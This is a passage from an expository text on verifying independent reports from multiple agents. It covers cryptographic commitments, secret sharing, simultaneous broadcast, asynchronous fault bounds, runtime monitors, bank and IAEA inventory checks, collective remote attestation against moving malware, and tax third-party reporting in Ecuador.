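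Some commitments also allow subtler copying. In a method by Torben Pedersen, an agent commits to a number *m* by publishing *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are public numbers and *r* is a random number that serves as the salt. (All the calculations use remainders after division by a large prime.) In the earlier example, two assessors' valuations must be within $10,000 of each other. If the honest assessor publishes such a commitment, the dishonest one can multiply it by *g*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to get a valid commitment to a valuation exactly $10,000 higher, without yet knowing either figure. When the honest assessor reveals *m* and *r*, the dishonest one reveals *m* + 10,000 and the same *r*.

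Cryptographers call a commitment non-malleable if nobody can turn it into a commitment to a related value. Faust, Käsper and Lucks note in *Efficient Simultaneous Broadcast* (2008) that the traditional definition still allows exact copies, so a verifier has to guard against those separately.

### Refusing to open

The last weakness is harder to fix. Chor and colleagues illustrate it with a group that wants to toss a fair coin over a network. Each agent commits to 0 or 1, and then they all open their commitments. The result is heads if the number of 1s is odd and tails if it is even. A commitment that nobody opens counts as 0.

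A cheat can commit to 1 and wait for everyone else to open. If the others reveal an odd number of 1s, opening produces tails and refusing produces heads. If they reveal an even number, the results are reversed. The cheat can therefore choose the result every time without breaking the commitment.

An agent who reports a fact can use the same trick to escape punishment. Suppose an insurance policy pays farmers in a valley if there was a frost overnight, and seven weather stations report yes or no. Three farmers each own one of the stations and commit to a false "yes". When the other four stations open their commitments and all four are "no", the three farmers can claim that their connections failed.

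One remedy is a deposit that an agent loses if it doesn't open its committed report. The deposit has to be at least as large as the penalty for an exposed lie. If the fine for a false report is $500 and the deposit is $100, a liar who is about to be exposed will give up the deposit instead. A $500 deposit removes the gain from refusing to open, but honest agents also lose it when their connections fail. A station that goes offline before opening 1 percent of its reports would lose an average of $5 per report.

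Deposits also don't recover the missing report. If the cheat in the coin toss has bet $10,000 on heads, choosing the result is worth losing a $500 deposit.

### Letting the others open a missing report

Refusing to open a report is pointless if the group can open it anyway. Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented, splits a secret into pieces that must be combined to recover it. To hide the number 4 from any single cheat, an agent can choose a line whose height at *x* = 0 is 4, such as 4 + 3*x*. It gives each of three other agents one of the line's heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 7, 10 and 13. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the 4, but one alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any height at *x* = 0. To hide the secret from *t* cheats, the agent uses a curve that takes *t* + 1 points to reconstruct.

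A dishonest agent could hand out inconsistent pieces. If the third piece were 20 instead of 13, the first two holders would recover 4 and the last two would recover -10. Chor and colleagues introduced verifiable secret sharing to prevent this. It lets everybody check that the pieces are consistent without learning the secret.

Paul Feldman later found a simpler check. For the line 4 + 3*x*, the agent publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 2³ = 8. The holder of the second piece confirms that 2¹⁰ equals 16 × 8², since both are 1,024. The holder of the false third piece finds that 2²⁰ is much larger than 16 × 8³ and complains. With such small numbers, anyone could work out the secret from the published 16. Real schemes again use remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes recovering the secret this way impractical.

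Chor and colleagues used verifiable secret sharing to build simultaneous broadcast, a procedure that imitates the dark room on an ordinary network. Its computing time roughly doubles with each cheat it must tolerate. Tolerating ten cheats multiplies that time by about a thousand, and tolerating fifty multiplies it by about a quadrillion, so the procedure suits only groups with few cheats.

Faust and colleagues offer a much cheaper protocol for agents who report repeatedly. At the start, each agent creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message, and a private key that decrypts it. The agent then splits the private key among the whole group by verifiable secret sharing. Each set of reports takes two rounds:

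1. Every agent encrypts its report with its own public key and a fresh random number, and broadcasts the result.
2. Every agent reveals its report and random number, and the others check them by repeating the encryption.

If an agent refuses or reveals something false, the others combine their pieces of its private key and decrypt the report. The key also prevents copying. If Owen broadcast a copy of a message that Ruth encrypted with her key, the copy would decrypt to gibberish with his key.

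The protocol works if fewer than half the agents are dishonest. Suppose *t* of the *n* agents cheat. Rebuilding a key must take at least *t* + 1 pieces, or the cheats could decrypt everyone's reports before committing to their own. The *n* − *t* honest agents must also have enough pieces to rebuild a key without the cheats' help. So *n* − *t* must be at least *t* + 1, which means *n* must be greater than 2*t*. With seven stations, the protocol can tolerate three cheats by requiring four pieces. Four cheats could read the reports early if four pieces were enough. If rebuilding a key took five pieces, the four cheats could withhold theirs and stop the three honest stations from rebuilding a missing key.

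This protocol takes less computation because it shares a key once instead of sharing every report separately. With 100 agents and up to 49 cheats, each agent needs about 200 exponentiations (the slowest step in the calculation) per set of reports when nobody misbehaves. A comparable protocol based on Pedersen's method needs about 4,900, roughly as many as this protocol needs for its initial setup.

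Faust and colleagues also had to define independence carefully, because two cheats' reports can each be independent of an honest agent's report and still reveal it when combined. Suppose the honest agent reports 0 or 1. If it reports 0, the cheats both report 0 or both report 1, with equal probability. If it reports 1, one cheat, chosen at random, reports 0 and the other reports 1. Each cheat's report is an even coin toss whatever the honest agent reports, but the two match only if the honest agent reported 0. Because the earlier definition allowed this, Faust and colleagues require the combined reports of every group of cheats to be independent of the honest agents' reports, and prove that their protocol satisfies this under a standard cryptographic assumption.

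Their protocol assumes that a broadcast message reaches everyone in the same form. Otherwise, an agent could send different commitments to different people and decide later which to open. Enforcing this on the internet takes extra messages, and without help such as a trusted directory of keys, it lowers the limit from just under half the agents to just under a third. The protocol also excludes anyone who misses an opening, including an honest agent whose connection failed. Faust and colleagues mention a version that opens the agent's report without exposing the agent's key, but it requires more proofs.

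*Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast* gives another protocol for an honest majority, designed to stay secure when it runs alongside other protocols. If most agents may be dishonest, the group can instead use time-lock encryption, which Arapinis, Lamprou and Zacharias define in *Astrolabous* as encryption that nobody can undo until a certain amount of time has passed. *Universally Composable Simultaneous Broadcast against a Dishonest Majority and Applications* (2023) uses it to build simultaneous broadcast. Refusing to open a report is then pointless, because anyone can decrypt it once that time has passed. But the lock has to last past the deadline even on the fastest computer a cheat might have.

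### What delay costs

All of these methods rely on deadlines, and a deadline is fair only if honest messages arrive in time. In asynchronous reporting, where delays have no known limit, a missing report may be late or withheld. This makes reports harder to compare, even if nobody copies anything.

Let *n* agents know the same fact, and let up to *t* of them be dishonest. The dishonest ones may agree on a lie or stay silent, while the rest tell the truth. If the verifier can insist on receiving all *n* reports, two simple conditions apply:

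- A lie is certain to cause a conflict if *n* > *t*, because at least one honest report contradicts it.
- The majority is certain to be right if *n* > 2*t*, because the *n* − *t* honest agents then outnumber the liars.

Suppose the verifier has to decide without knowing how long a message may take. If it waited for more than *n* − *t* reports, *t* silent agents could make it wait forever, so it has to decide after *n* − *t*. But the *t* missing agents may all be honest, in which case all *t* liars have reported and only *n* − 2*t* of the reports are honest. A conflict is certain only if this number is at least 1, so *n* must be greater than 2*t*. The majority is certain to be right only if *n* − 2*t* is greater than *t*, so *n* must be greater than 3*t*.

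| | All reports arrive | Most liars among 7 agents | Only *n* − *t* reports arrive | Most liars among 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie always causes a conflict | *n* > *t* | 6 | *n* > 2*t* | 3 |
| The majority is always right | *n* > 2*t* | 3 | *n* > 3*t* | 2 |

For the seven weather stations, the worst cases under delay are as follows:

- With two liars, the insurer waits for five reports. At least three are honest, so the majority is right.
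- With three liars, it waits for four reports. Three may be false, so the insurer sees a conflict but may believe the wrong side.
- With four liars, it waits for three reports. All three may be the same lie, and the insurer sees perfect agreement.

These are worst cases. If three liars and four honest stations reported in random order, the first four to report would include all three liars only 4 times in 35. But liars can report promptly, and one who can interfere with the network may be able to delay the honest stations' reports. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, therefore assume that the adversary controls the delays. The adversary can then choose up to *t* honest agents and force the rest to finish without them.

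A verifier with no deadline can tolerate more liars by waiting until *t* + 1 reports agree, instead of waiting for a set number of reports. At most *t* agents lie, so at least one of the matching reports is honest and the value must be true. If every honest message eventually arrives, the *n* − *t* honest agents can supply enough matching reports whenever *n* is greater than 2*t*. The insurer could therefore tolerate three liars again by waiting for four matching reports, but it couldn't say when it would pay, and it might wait forever if messages can be lost.

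### Replacing a trusted mediator

The insurer receives the reports and compares them itself. Sometimes the agents want a mediator who collects their private information and tells each of them what to do, without revealing anyone's report to the others. If they trust no one to do this, can they get the same result by exchanging messages among themselves?

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) study this question in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, where two kinds of agents may deviate. Up to *k* agents may collude to get more of what they want, and up to *t* others may do anything, because nobody knows what they want. An equilibrium is (*k*, *t*)-robust if, roughly, the first group can't gain by deviating and the second can't make anyone else worse off.

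Delays also make an equilibrium harder to define. Agents can calculate their average gain from lying only if they know how likely each delay is, and they usually don't. Abraham and colleagues therefore require that agents gain nothing by deviating, whatever the delays turn out to be.

The number of agents needed depends on the network and on what else is available. The last column gives the smallest group that can handle one troublemaker of each kind.

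| Network | Extra conditions | Number of agents | Smallest group for *k* = *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | None | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |
| Synchronous | Punishment | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| Asynchronous | None | *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* | 9 |
| Asynchronous | Punishment | *n* > 3*k* + 4*t* | 8 |
| Asynchronous | Small errors allowed | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 |
| Asynchronous | Both | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 |

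Without extra conditions, delay again raises the number of agents required by the number of troublemakers. Seven agents could replace the mediator in a synchronous network, but nine would be needed if messages could take any amount of time. The requirements are higher than for the weather stations because the agents have to carry out the mediator's calculation themselves while keeping their information private.

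Geffner and Halpern prove that the bound *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* can't be improved in general. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) reports essentially matching limits for synchronous networks.

"Punishment" in the table means that the honest agents can jointly choose actions that leave the deviators worse off than the equilibrium would, and that everyone knows what the colluding agents want. In an asynchronous network, a deviator might stop sending messages and leave the others waiting. Abraham and colleagues deal with this by letting each agent leave instructions, like a will, in case the conversation never ends. If those instructions are to carry out the punishment, stalling no longer benefits the deviator.

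This remedy isn't always available. If an agent that never finishes talking gets a default action, a punishment helps only if the default action is the punishment. Allowing small errors means the outcome may differ slightly from what the mediator would have produced, and agents may gain a little by deviating.

### Lying about who failed

Agents can also lie about the network. If messages sometimes go missing, an agent can falsely claim that a message never came, or that a crashed computer was still running. In *Rational Consensus*, Halpern and Vilaça (2020) study a group that has to agree on one member's preference, 0 or 1. Each member's preference should have an equal chance of being chosen. Every agent likes its own preference best and a failure to agree least. Up to *f* agents may crash. Every message sent arrives in the same round, so the only uncertainty is who has crashed.

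In a simple protocol, each participant broadcasts a preference with some random numbers, then forwards whatever it hears from the others. After *f* + 1 rounds, the sum of the random numbers determines whose preference wins.

Suppose there are seven agents, and agent 2 crashes after sending its preference only to agent 1. If agent 1 forwards the message, each of the seven preferences has a 1 in 7 chance of winning. If agent 1 pretends to have crashed too, nobody else learns agent 2's preference. The others already have agent 1's preference, so its chance of winning rises to 1 in 6. But the group assumes that at most *f* agents can crash. If *f* agents other than agent 1 really do crash, the group will notice more than *f* failures and won't agree on anything. This is unlikely if crashes are rare and *f* is large, so agent 1 may gain on average by pretending.

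Halpern and Vilaça's protocol makes three changes:

- It chooses only among agents who still appeared to be working in the first round without a new crash. Pretending to crash can therefore cost an agent its own chance of winning.
- It uses secret sharing to hide the random numbers that choose the winner until the last round. No agent can tell whether it is about to lose while it still has time to interfere.
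- It uses other random numbers as receipts. In every round, each agent sends fresh numbers with its messages, and anyone who claims to have heard from it must repeat the right number.

Agents can use the receipts to catch an agent who falsely claims that a crashed computer was still sending messages. In a group of seven, the random numbers run from 0 to 6, so a liar who guesses one has a 1 in 7 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the agents who notice the inconsistency refuse to agree on anything, which the liar likes even less than losing. Digital signatures would serve the same purpose, but random numbers require no cryptographic assumptions.

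Receipts don't help when somebody denies receiving a message that did arrive, and Halpern and Vilaça prove that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose one agent prefers 1 and all the others prefer 0. The group has to choose 0 if that agent crashes before sending anything, but there must be some chance that it chooses 1 if the agent sends all its messages. So if the agent gets one more message out each time before crashing, some message must be the first to give 1 a chance. Whoever receives that message prefers 0, and would do better by pretending it never came.

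This argument applies to any fair protocol if even one agent can crash. But it works only if the recipient knows that this particular message matters, which requires knowing who will crash and when, and what everyone prefers. In practice, an agent has to guess these things. Halpern and Vilaça prove that honesty is an equilibrium of their protocol if *f* + 1 is less than *n*, so seven agents can tolerate up to five crashes. They assume that crashes don't favor particular agents and that news usually reaches somebody who survives. The result also covers only agents who lie alone.

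### When the monitor should say it doesn't know

The verifier can reach a false conclusion even if every agent is honest. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) consider an adversary who can delay or block reports but can't forge or change them. A monitor combines the reports it receives to check whether a group of devices has broken a rule.

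Suppose two surveillance drones may transmit for a combined total of no more than ten minutes. The first reports six minutes, and no report arrives from the second. The second drone may also have transmitted for six minutes and had its report jammed, or it may not have transmitted and had nothing to report. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so it can't tell whether the drones exceeded the limit.

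Kekatos and colleagues prove that no monitor in this position can have all three of the following properties:

- It is sound, which means that it never gives a false all-clear or a false alarm.
- It is decisive, which means that it never answers "unknown".
- It is available, which means that it always answers by the deadline.

A sound monitor with a deadline must therefore sometimes abstain. The proof doesn't apply if the monitor can wait indefinitely, or if messages have a known maximum delay, since silence beyond that limit is informative.

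The monitor must detect missing reports to decide when to abstain. If each drone numbers its reports and the monitor receives 1, 2 and 4, then report 3 exists but hasn't arrived. If the last report is missing, no later number exposes the gap, so each drone also sends a regular summary giving the number of its latest report and the current time. If the summaries stop, the monitor uses its own clock to detect that the drone has gone silent. The monitor gives an all-clear only for the period that every drone has accounted for.

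Kekatos and colleagues tested these methods on a four-robot surveillance swarm, with a language model planning its missions. Gap detection and the clock caught different problems. The monitor gave one false all-clear without gap detection when a report went missing, and two without the clock when a robot was jammed. It gave none when a robot was jammed without gap detection or when a report went missing without the clock.

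The monitor also needs to track which robots are supposed to be reporting. In another test, each robot watched one sector, and a robot either left its sector uncovered or stayed there while its reports were blocked. A monitor that treated silent robots as gone and stopped expecting their reports gave 24 false all-clears. One that treated them as still present gave none, but left unresolved 27 checks that the robot's departure had already settled. When departing robots sent a numbered departure message, both problems disappeared.

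It also matters who numbers the reports. The robots sent theirs through a coordinator, and the researchers simulated what happened when it was destroyed along with reports it hadn't yet passed on. If the coordinator had assigned the numbers, its replacement started a new sequence, so the lost reports left no visible gap. The monitor kept giving false all-clears for 22 checks, until the mission ended. This fell to 7 checks when the robots numbered their own reports, and to zero when the monitor also limited its verdicts to the period that every robot had accounted for.

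None of this exposes a robot that leaves something out of its own reports, because it can still number the reports it does send consecutively. Kekatos and colleagues note that the monitor would need an independent witness to detect the omission.

A further experiment measured the overhead of the summaries and what they prevent. It combined three missions: one without faults, one with a missing report and one with a jammed robot.

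| What each robot sent | Bytes per robot and period | False all-clears | Answers of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports and summaries | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the reports and summaries | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Summaries only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All reports, no summaries | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

The summaries made up less than 7 percent of the data. Without them, the monitor always gave a definite answer, but 35 percent of its answers were false all-clears. With them, it gave no false all-clears but abstained 38 percent of the time. It would probably abstain less often in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately suppressed evidence in two of the three missions.

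Abstaining is only useful if the monitor can sometimes reach a conclusion. When the robots sent half their reports along with the summaries, the monitor still gave no false all-clears, but it returned "unknown" at every check and never detected the violation.

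## Stocks and devices counted at the same moment

The monitor in the last section had to abstain when reports went missing. Even when every report arrives and is true, a verifier can reach a false conclusion if someone moves items between counts.

### Fifty sacks and a truck

Suppose a trader has borrowed money against 200 sacks of coffee, 100 in each of two warehouses. The trader has secretly sold 50 of them, so the north warehouse holds 100 and the south one holds 50. The lender sends inspectors to count the sacks.

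| When the inspectors count | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warehouses at noon on Monday | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| North on Monday, south on Tuesday | 100 | 100 | 200 |

On the second schedule, a truck carries 50 sacks south overnight and the inspectors count them twice, the same error as with the crates in the first section.

Keeping the warehouse managers apart wouldn't expose this, and the two counts can't contradict each other, since they cover different buildings. The lender can only compare the total with the trader's claim, which works only if no sack is counted twice.

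A same-moment count works even if everybody colludes, while comparing reports usually doesn't. Whatever the trader, the managers and the driver agree on, 150 sacks can't fill 200 places at noon on Monday. This holds only if the inspectors do the counting themselves, because if the managers send in their own figures, the south manager can write "100".

Counting only some of the sites at once gives weaker protection. If ten warehouses claim 100 sacks each and the inspectors can count three at a time, a trader who can move sacks between rounds needs only 300 to pass every count. Even if the inspectors counted nine at once, the trader could still hide the loss of 100 sacks.

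The lender has cheaper options than counting every warehouse at once. An inspector can count the north warehouse, seal it, and take a day to reach the south one. If the drive takes three hours, two counts an hour apart are as good as simultaneous ones, because the sacks can't be moved in time. An inspector can also visit one random warehouse unannounced. If ten warehouses share 900 sacks, at least one of them is short at any time, so each visit has at least a 10 percent chance of finding a shortage. After 22 visits, the chance of having found one is at least 90 percent.

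### Banks that report on a day already past

If one bank reports its cash on Monday and another on Tuesday, an overnight transfer can put the same money in both reports. A common reporting date prevents this, but a bank that knows the date in advance can still prepare for it.

According to Chest of Books' *III Reports*, American bank supervisors used to ask for reports on fixed dates, and some banks arranged their affairs to look their best on those days, a practice called window dressing. The Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who supervises national banks, therefore began asking about days that had already passed. On July 3, for example, the Comptroller might ask every national bank for its assets and liabilities on June 26.

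The power to do this came from *An Act regulating the Reports of National Banking Associations*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1869. Every national bank had to file at least five reports a year, each giving its position at the close of business on "any past day" the Comptroller chose. The bank had five days to respond. Its president or cashier had to swear to the report, at least three directors had to sign it, and the bank had to publish it in a local newspaper. A late report cost the bank $100 a day.

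A bank that receives the request on July 3 can't change how much cash it held on June 26. It could falsify its books, but then an officer would have to swear to false figures. It could also report late, and would have reason to if hiding its position was worth more than the penalty of $100 a day. The deposits for unopened reports, described in the last section, have the same weakness when they are too small.

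Surprise also makes window dressing expensive. Suppose a bank is open 300 days a year and has to pay a fee to borrow extra cash for one night. If it knows the five reporting dates, it pays five times. If it doesn't, borrowing on any one night has only a 1 in 60 chance of helping. To be certain of looking good it would have to borrow every night, and it would then really hold the extra cash all year. (The Comptroller has to be unpredictable for this to work. If the chosen day always fell in the last week of June, banks would need to prepare for only that week.)

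The 2021 edition of the U.S. Code still included the words "any past day." But according to notes on the statute published by CustomsMobile, a 1960 amendment put banks' reports of condition under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, and banks now file their regular reports for the last day of each quarter, a date known years in advance.

Suppose a bank normally holds $5 million in cash and wants to show $8 million on December 31. It can borrow $3 million on December 30 and repay it on January 2. Its report will accurately show $8 million in cash, along with the new debt, but a reader can't tell that the extra cash was there for only three nights. If the lender is another bank, its report will show $3 million less cash, so the common date prevents the two banks from counting the same money twice, but it doesn't make either report typical of the rest of the quarter.

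A supervisor who has to use known dates could ask for the average daily closing balance instead. The loan would add $3 million to the balance on two of the quarter's 92 days, raising the average by about $65,000.

### Nuclear material on loan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. Its 2022 Safeguards Glossary lists borrowing as one way to conceal a diversion, in which the state fills the gap with material from another of its facilities during the inspection.

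Suppose two facilities each declare 50 kilograms of plutonium, but the state has secretly removed 8 kilograms from one of them. (The IAEA calls 8 kilograms a significant quantity, meaning it might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.) If inspectors visit the two facilities a week apart, the state can move 8 kilograms between visits and show them 50 kilograms each time.

The IAEA's remedy is to inspect two or more facilities in the same state at the same time or shortly after one another. The facilities may be of the same type, such as reactors that use the same kind of fuel assembly, or handle the same material at different stages. An operator can hardly borrow an assembly of a kind the reactor doesn't use, so inspectors don't need to visit every facility in the country at once.

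That would be impossible anyway in states with many facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities that year at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of just over two each.

Advance notice makes borrowing easier. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, and a week's notice otherwise. If the nearest lender is six hours away by truck, a day is plenty of time to bring in the material. The inspectors then have to visit the lender too, before anyone can return the material.

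Shorter notice can make this second visit unnecessary. At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA may replace simultaneous inspections with short notice random inspections. These need to be both random and at short notice. If the IAEA picked a random date but announced it a day ahead, there would still be time for the truck. If it gave no notice but came on the same date every year, the operator would have a year to prepare.

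These inspections also use what the IAEA calls mailbox declarations, in which the plant's operator submits operating data in near real time. The operator must therefore state what the plant holds before learning whether inspectors are coming, much as Ruth and Owen had to post their hashes before seeing each other's answers. If the declaration lists 40 fuel assemblies and the inspectors find 36, the operator can no longer submit a different figure.

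Even an accurate simultaneous count, if held only once a year, might reveal missing plutonium long after a state had made a weapon from it. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, compared with 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium.

Simultaneous counts also don't detect dummy fuel assemblies, which the glossary lists as another way to conceal a diversion, so inspectors have to measure items as well as count them. And a state with a secret stockpile could use it to cover a shortage, because inspectors can't time a visit to a facility they don't know about.

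### Malware that moves between devices

Now suppose a factory has hundreds of small computers controlling its pumps and valves, and its owner wants to know whether anyone has tampered with their software. A verifier can check one of these devices by remote attestation:

1. The verifier sends the device a new random number.
2. A protected part of the device puts the number, the contents of its program memory and a secret key through a hash function, and sends back the result.
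3. The verifier, which also has the key, compares this with the result that the correct software would give.

Malware on the device can't calculate the right answer because it can't read the key, and it can't reuse an old answer because the number is new. Collective remote attestation extends this check to many devices.

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 collective remote attestation protocols. In the paper, a device is healthy at a given time if its state is on the list of acceptable states for that time. A verdict is weakly correct if a device reported as healthy really is healthy. It is strongly correct if, in addition, a device reported as unhealthy really is unhealthy.

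These definitions cover one device at one time. For a set of devices *P* checked during an interval *T*, Ahmadi and colleagues define two kinds of correctness:

- Asynchronous correctness: for every device *p* in *P*, there is some time *t* in *T* at which the verdict on *p* is correct (∀*p* ∃*t*).
- Synchronous correctness: there is some time *t* in *T* at which the verdicts on all devices *p* in *P* are correct (∃*t* ∀*p*).

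The two definitions differ only in the order of "every device" and "some time", so each device can have its own time under the first, while one time has to work for all of them under the second.

Malware can exploit this difference by moving between devices:

| Time | Pump controller | Valve controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Healthy, and passes its check | Infected |
| 9:02 | Infected by malware from the valve controller | Healthy, after the malware restores the original software |
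| 9:05 | Infected | Healthy, and passes its check |

Each verdict was correct when its device was checked, even though one device or the other was infected the whole time. The malware moves to a device the verifier has already checked, whereas the coffee trader moved sacks to wherever the inspectors were going.

Ahmadi and colleagues classify only five of the 40 protocols as aiming for synchronous correctness, and one of those five probably achieves it but does not guarantee it. The usual obstacle is that synchronous checks require closely synchronized clocks or special hardware, which small, cheap devices often lack.

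A synchronous check at a known time has the same weakness as a bank report for a known date. Malware can erase itself from every device before the check, and an attacker can reinfect them afterward. Some protocols therefore choose the times with a random number generator that runs on a secret seed in protected hardware, which lets the device calculate when the next check is due without revealing the time to the malware.

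### What a same-moment check requires

A more recent design, TRAIN, tries to make synchronous checks practical. Frolikov, Prapty and colleagues (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, describe two versions, one for devices with synchronized clocks and one for devices with only a timer. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", the gap in which a device can change after passing a check.)

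In the version with clocks, the verifier's request names the time at which every device must perform the check. Devices pass the request along from one to the next, so the verifier has to allow enough time for it to reach the farthest one:

check time = current time + number of hops × (time to pass on the request + time to verify it) + a safety margin

If the farthest device is five hops away, each hop takes 20 milliseconds plus 5 to verify the request, and the margin is 50 milliseconds, the verifier sets the check for 175 milliseconds from now. Frolikov and colleagues note that a suitable clock costs less than 60 cents.

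Devices without clocks can use their position in the network to work out how long to wait. With the same delays, a device one hop from the verifier receives the request 100 milliseconds before a device five hops away, so it waits 100 milliseconds longer. The checks then happen at nearly the same time, unless a hop takes longer than expected.

Both versions need the network to stay connected during the check, without changes that affect message routes. The protected part of the device must also control the timer and the network connection, or malware could postpone the check. A report can arrive somewhat late without spoiling the comparison, because it includes the time of the check and the secret key prevents malware from altering that time. If a report doesn't arrive before the deadline, the verifier lists the device as silent rather than infected.

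A same-moment check also interrupts all the devices at once. Frolikov and colleagues cite a small processor that takes about 450 milliseconds to calculate a keyed hash of only 4 kilobytes of memory. Staggered checks might let one controller cover for another during that time, which is impossible if every controller in the factory stops together.

TRAIN shortens the interruption by not reading the whole program. It can build on an earlier design, RATA, which records in protected memory when the device's program last changed. The device then only has to report that timestamp, which takes 32 bytes however large the program is. TRAIN can instead build on CASU, which prevents unauthorized changes to the program, so the device only has to show that it is still working.

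RATA's record also exposes malware that erases itself before a check. Restoring the original software counts as a change, so the recorded time no longer matches the one the verifier has on file. Like the bank's average balance, the record covers the whole period since the last check, so keeping the time of the next check secret is much less important.

It even makes staggered checks more informative. Suppose the pump controller's record shows at 9:00 that its approved software hasn't changed, and the valve controller's record shows the same at 9:05. The valve controller's software must also have been unchanged at 9:00, so both devices were running approved software then. The malware in the table couldn't have passed these checks, because restoring the valve controller's software at 9:02 would have changed that controller's record.

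Performing the checks together still helps because it makes the result more up to date. Frolikov and colleagues give an example in which device A passes its check and then becomes infected before device B passes its own. The verifier wrongly concludes that both are now healthy. If both checks had happened at the later time, A would have failed. But even a perfectly synchronized check can't rule out an infection one second later. The record or lock used in each design also doesn't catch an attack that makes unmodified software run its instructions in the wrong order.

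*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses another gap, the time between a device's check and its owner's next connection to it. During the check, the device creates a new key for communicating with its owner. This requires a stored secret, which the device's security chip releases only if the software matches the approved version. The owner therefore doesn't have to rely on an earlier verdict when setting up the connection. This shortens the gap for each device, whether or not other devices perform their checks at the same time.

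### One device checked piece by piece

Malware can use the same trick inside a single device. If the check reads memory from beginning to end, malware near the end can wait until the check has passed the beginning and then move there. The traditional solution is to stop all other software until the check finishes, which freezes the memory at one moment but also stops the device from doing its job.

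An alternative called SMARM divides the memory into blocks and reads them in a secret random order. Between reads, the device can do other work and malware can move to another block, but the secret order hides which blocks have already been checked.

Suppose there are *n* blocks and the malware fits into one of them. Its best strategy is to jump to a random block after each reading. Each time, it has a 1 in *n* chance of landing in the block that the check reads next, so its chance of surviving the whole check is:

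(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ

For large *n*, this is about 37 percent. That is far too high for a single check, but the device can repeat the process in a new order each time. After seven rounds, the malware's chance of escaping is below 0.1 percent.

*SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) tests this method on FreeRTOS and Zephyr, two operating systems for small devices that have to respond on time. With small blocks, the devices' regular tasks ran almost normally, while large blocks caused serious delays. But using smaller blocks means the device has more of them to check, and it has to store their order where malware can't read it. An order for 1,024 blocks takes 10,240 bits of protected memory. *SMARM+* offers two variants that need less, including one that uses a fixed amount for any number of blocks, but both affect the check's duration and energy use.

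A verifier could also check the devices in a network one at a time in a secret random order. Malware that could move freely between devices would face the same odds only if it couldn't tell which ones had already been checked. That information is harder to hide on a network, because malware on one device may be able to overhear the requests sent to others.

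## Checking reports against only part of the information

An agent whose report has several parts can tell the truth in the parts that a verifier can compare and lie in the rest, much as malware can survive a check by moving to memory that the check has already read. In earlier sections, information was missing because only one of two senders reported or because a network lost messages. Here every report arrives, but the verifier has independent information about only part of each one.

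### Sales that customers also report

Companies in Ecuador pay income tax on their profits, so they can reduce their tax by declaring too little revenue or too much in costs. The tax authority can check part of the revenue against information from others, which economists call third-party reporting. A company's business customers must list what they bought from each supplier if they want to deduct it from their own value-added tax, and the authority adds up the purchases listed from that company. It also has customs, bank and credit card records. The total leaves out most cash sales to the public, so a company's true revenue is usually at least as high as the total.

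Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied the authority's first large-scale use of these records. In 2011 and 2012, the authority e-mailed almost 8,000 notices asking companies to correct tax returns they had already filed. The notices about 2008 returns said only that the authority's records showed more revenue than the company had declared. Those about 2009 and 2010 returns also gave the authority's revenue figure.

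| | Figure withheld (2008 returns) | Figure disclosed (2009 and 2010 returns) |
|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 3,136 | 4,857 |
| Notices that led to an amended return | 19% | 14% |
| Amended returns that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 36% |
| Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy, if the company added any | 36 cents | 93 cents |

In all three years, companies that declared more revenue also declared an average of 96 cents more in costs for each extra dollar of revenue. Their taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy, even when they knew the authority's figure.

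The sample notice that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce gives declared revenue of $190,500 and a third-party figure of $255,300, a difference of $64,800. A company that responded at the average rates would report about $60,000 more in revenue and $58,000 more in costs. After employees received their legal share of the profit, it would owe about $500 in extra tax. If it accepted the third-party figure and left its costs unchanged, it would owe almost $13,800.

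The original returns were close to simultaneous reports, because companies filed them without seeing their customers' lists. About 24 percent of all corporate returns for 2009 and 2010 declared less revenue than the third-party records showed. The amended returns were sequential reports, because companies filed them after learning the authority's figure. By then they knew how much revenue they could no longer hide and how much they still could. A large number of exact matches with the authority's figure is therefore suspicious when that figure leaves out most cash sales.

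Companies that had to guess the figure mostly guessed too low, and their amended returns still contradicted the records. A tax office could use such contradictions to decide whom to audit, but a company that matches the figure gives it no further clue. However, the authority didn't choose at random which companies would see the figure, and it changed its selection method after the first round, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference.

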